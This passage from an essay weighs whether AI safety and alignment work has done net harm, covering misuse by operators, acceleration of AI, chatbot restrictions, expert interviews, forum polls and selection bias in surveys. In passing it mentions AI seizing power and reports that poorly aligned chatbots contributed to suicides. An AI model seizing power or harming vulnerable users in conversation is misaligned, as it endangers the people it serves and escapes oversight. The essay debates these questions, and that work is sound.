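Alignment methods can also do harm without speeding anything up. A model that reliably does what its operator wants is safer with a decent operator but more dangerous with a dictator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) says that whether alignment work increases the risk of misuse is an empirical question that depends on circumstances. It suggests looking for ways to prevent AI from seizing power without also giving people fine control over everything it does, and doesn't recommend giving up on alignment.

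A comparison of harm and benefit can include acceleration as another harm. If safety work removed 2 points of risk from AI takeover but added 1 point from misuse and 1.2 points from acceleration, total risk would rise by 0.2 points, even though the work had reduced the risk it was meant to reduce.

*Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, but it rejects calls to stop their research. It argues that poorly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides, and that the stakes will rise as AI acts with less supervision. Ngo is harsher, saying that Anthropic's early research on making models "harmless" was partly about ideological control, since its main examples of harmful behaviour involved gender bias, insults to mentally ill people and opinions on gay marriage. He admits that it's hard to trace which people or methods made current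 models politically biased. He also thinks that AI companies copied their approach from social media platforms, which had been removing offensive posts for years. If so, the companies would probably have restricted their chatbots without people worried about extinction, and the safety movement is responsible for little of this harm.

### What people in the field think

FAR AI, a safety research organisation, published interviews with 17 AI safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked each of them roughly the same questions, including whether the movement had made any big mistakes. They disagreed about what the mistakes were. Some said the movement had contributed to a race by supporting the leading AGI companies. Others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause, relied too much on theory, put people off with extreme views or ignored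 government policy for too long.

These answers don't show whether the harm exceeded the benefit. An expert who regrets the support for AGI companies may still think the movement did far more good than harm, but had no reason to say so when asked about mistakes. The interviewer also asked people to imagine that the movement had prevented a catastrophe and explain how, which assumes success. The interviewer warns that when five people made a point, the other twelve didn't necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every interview.

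The interviewer chose people for their seniority, their variety of views and backgrounds, and how easy they were to reach. All 17 took the risk of extinction at least somewhat seriously. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Ngo was one of the 17, so anyone who cites both the interviews and his essays is partly counting his views twice.

Polls on an effective altruism forum are even less informative. *Polls on de accelerating AI* reports that of the 39 people who voted on the general question, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if AI reached a certain threshold. Only 5%, or two people, wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American company. Of the 27 who voted on personal choices, about 70% thought it was acceptable to work at an AI company, and roughly half of those also accepted work on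 capabilities. The pollster notes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that forum users don't necessarily represent the people with money, power or influence. Even if the 39 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 15 percentage points. They also voted on what should happen next, so someone could have wanted a pause because they thought the movement had failed or because they thought its warnings had been right.

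In 2026 a critic argued online that "capacity-building", which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, had probably been strongly net-negative if one counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results. One respondent, who thinks some capacity-building is extremely good for the world and some extremely bad, found this quite plausible but not obvious. They said that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits as broadly, including a long public record of having worried about AI for unselfish reasons. Another participant defended the movement more confidently, saying that without it the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully.

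The most favourable estimate comes from a commenter in the argument about Conjecture's post, who put the harm safety research does by speeding up AI at 1% to 10% of the good it does, and personally favoured about 1%. If that is right, the break-even rule isn't close to being met. But the estimate covers safety research in general, not starting AI companies, and the commenter assumed that the research has real benefits, which many critics dispute.

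Counting such opinions would be a poor way to measure how common they are, because people choose whether to stay in the field and whether to join an argument. Suppose 1,000 people have worked on AI safety and 20% of them think the movement has been net-negative. If half of those 200 have left the field and everyone else has stayed, a perfect survey of current researchers would give a figure of 11%. If the 200 are four times as likely as the others to join an online debate on the subject, half the people in the debate will hold that view.
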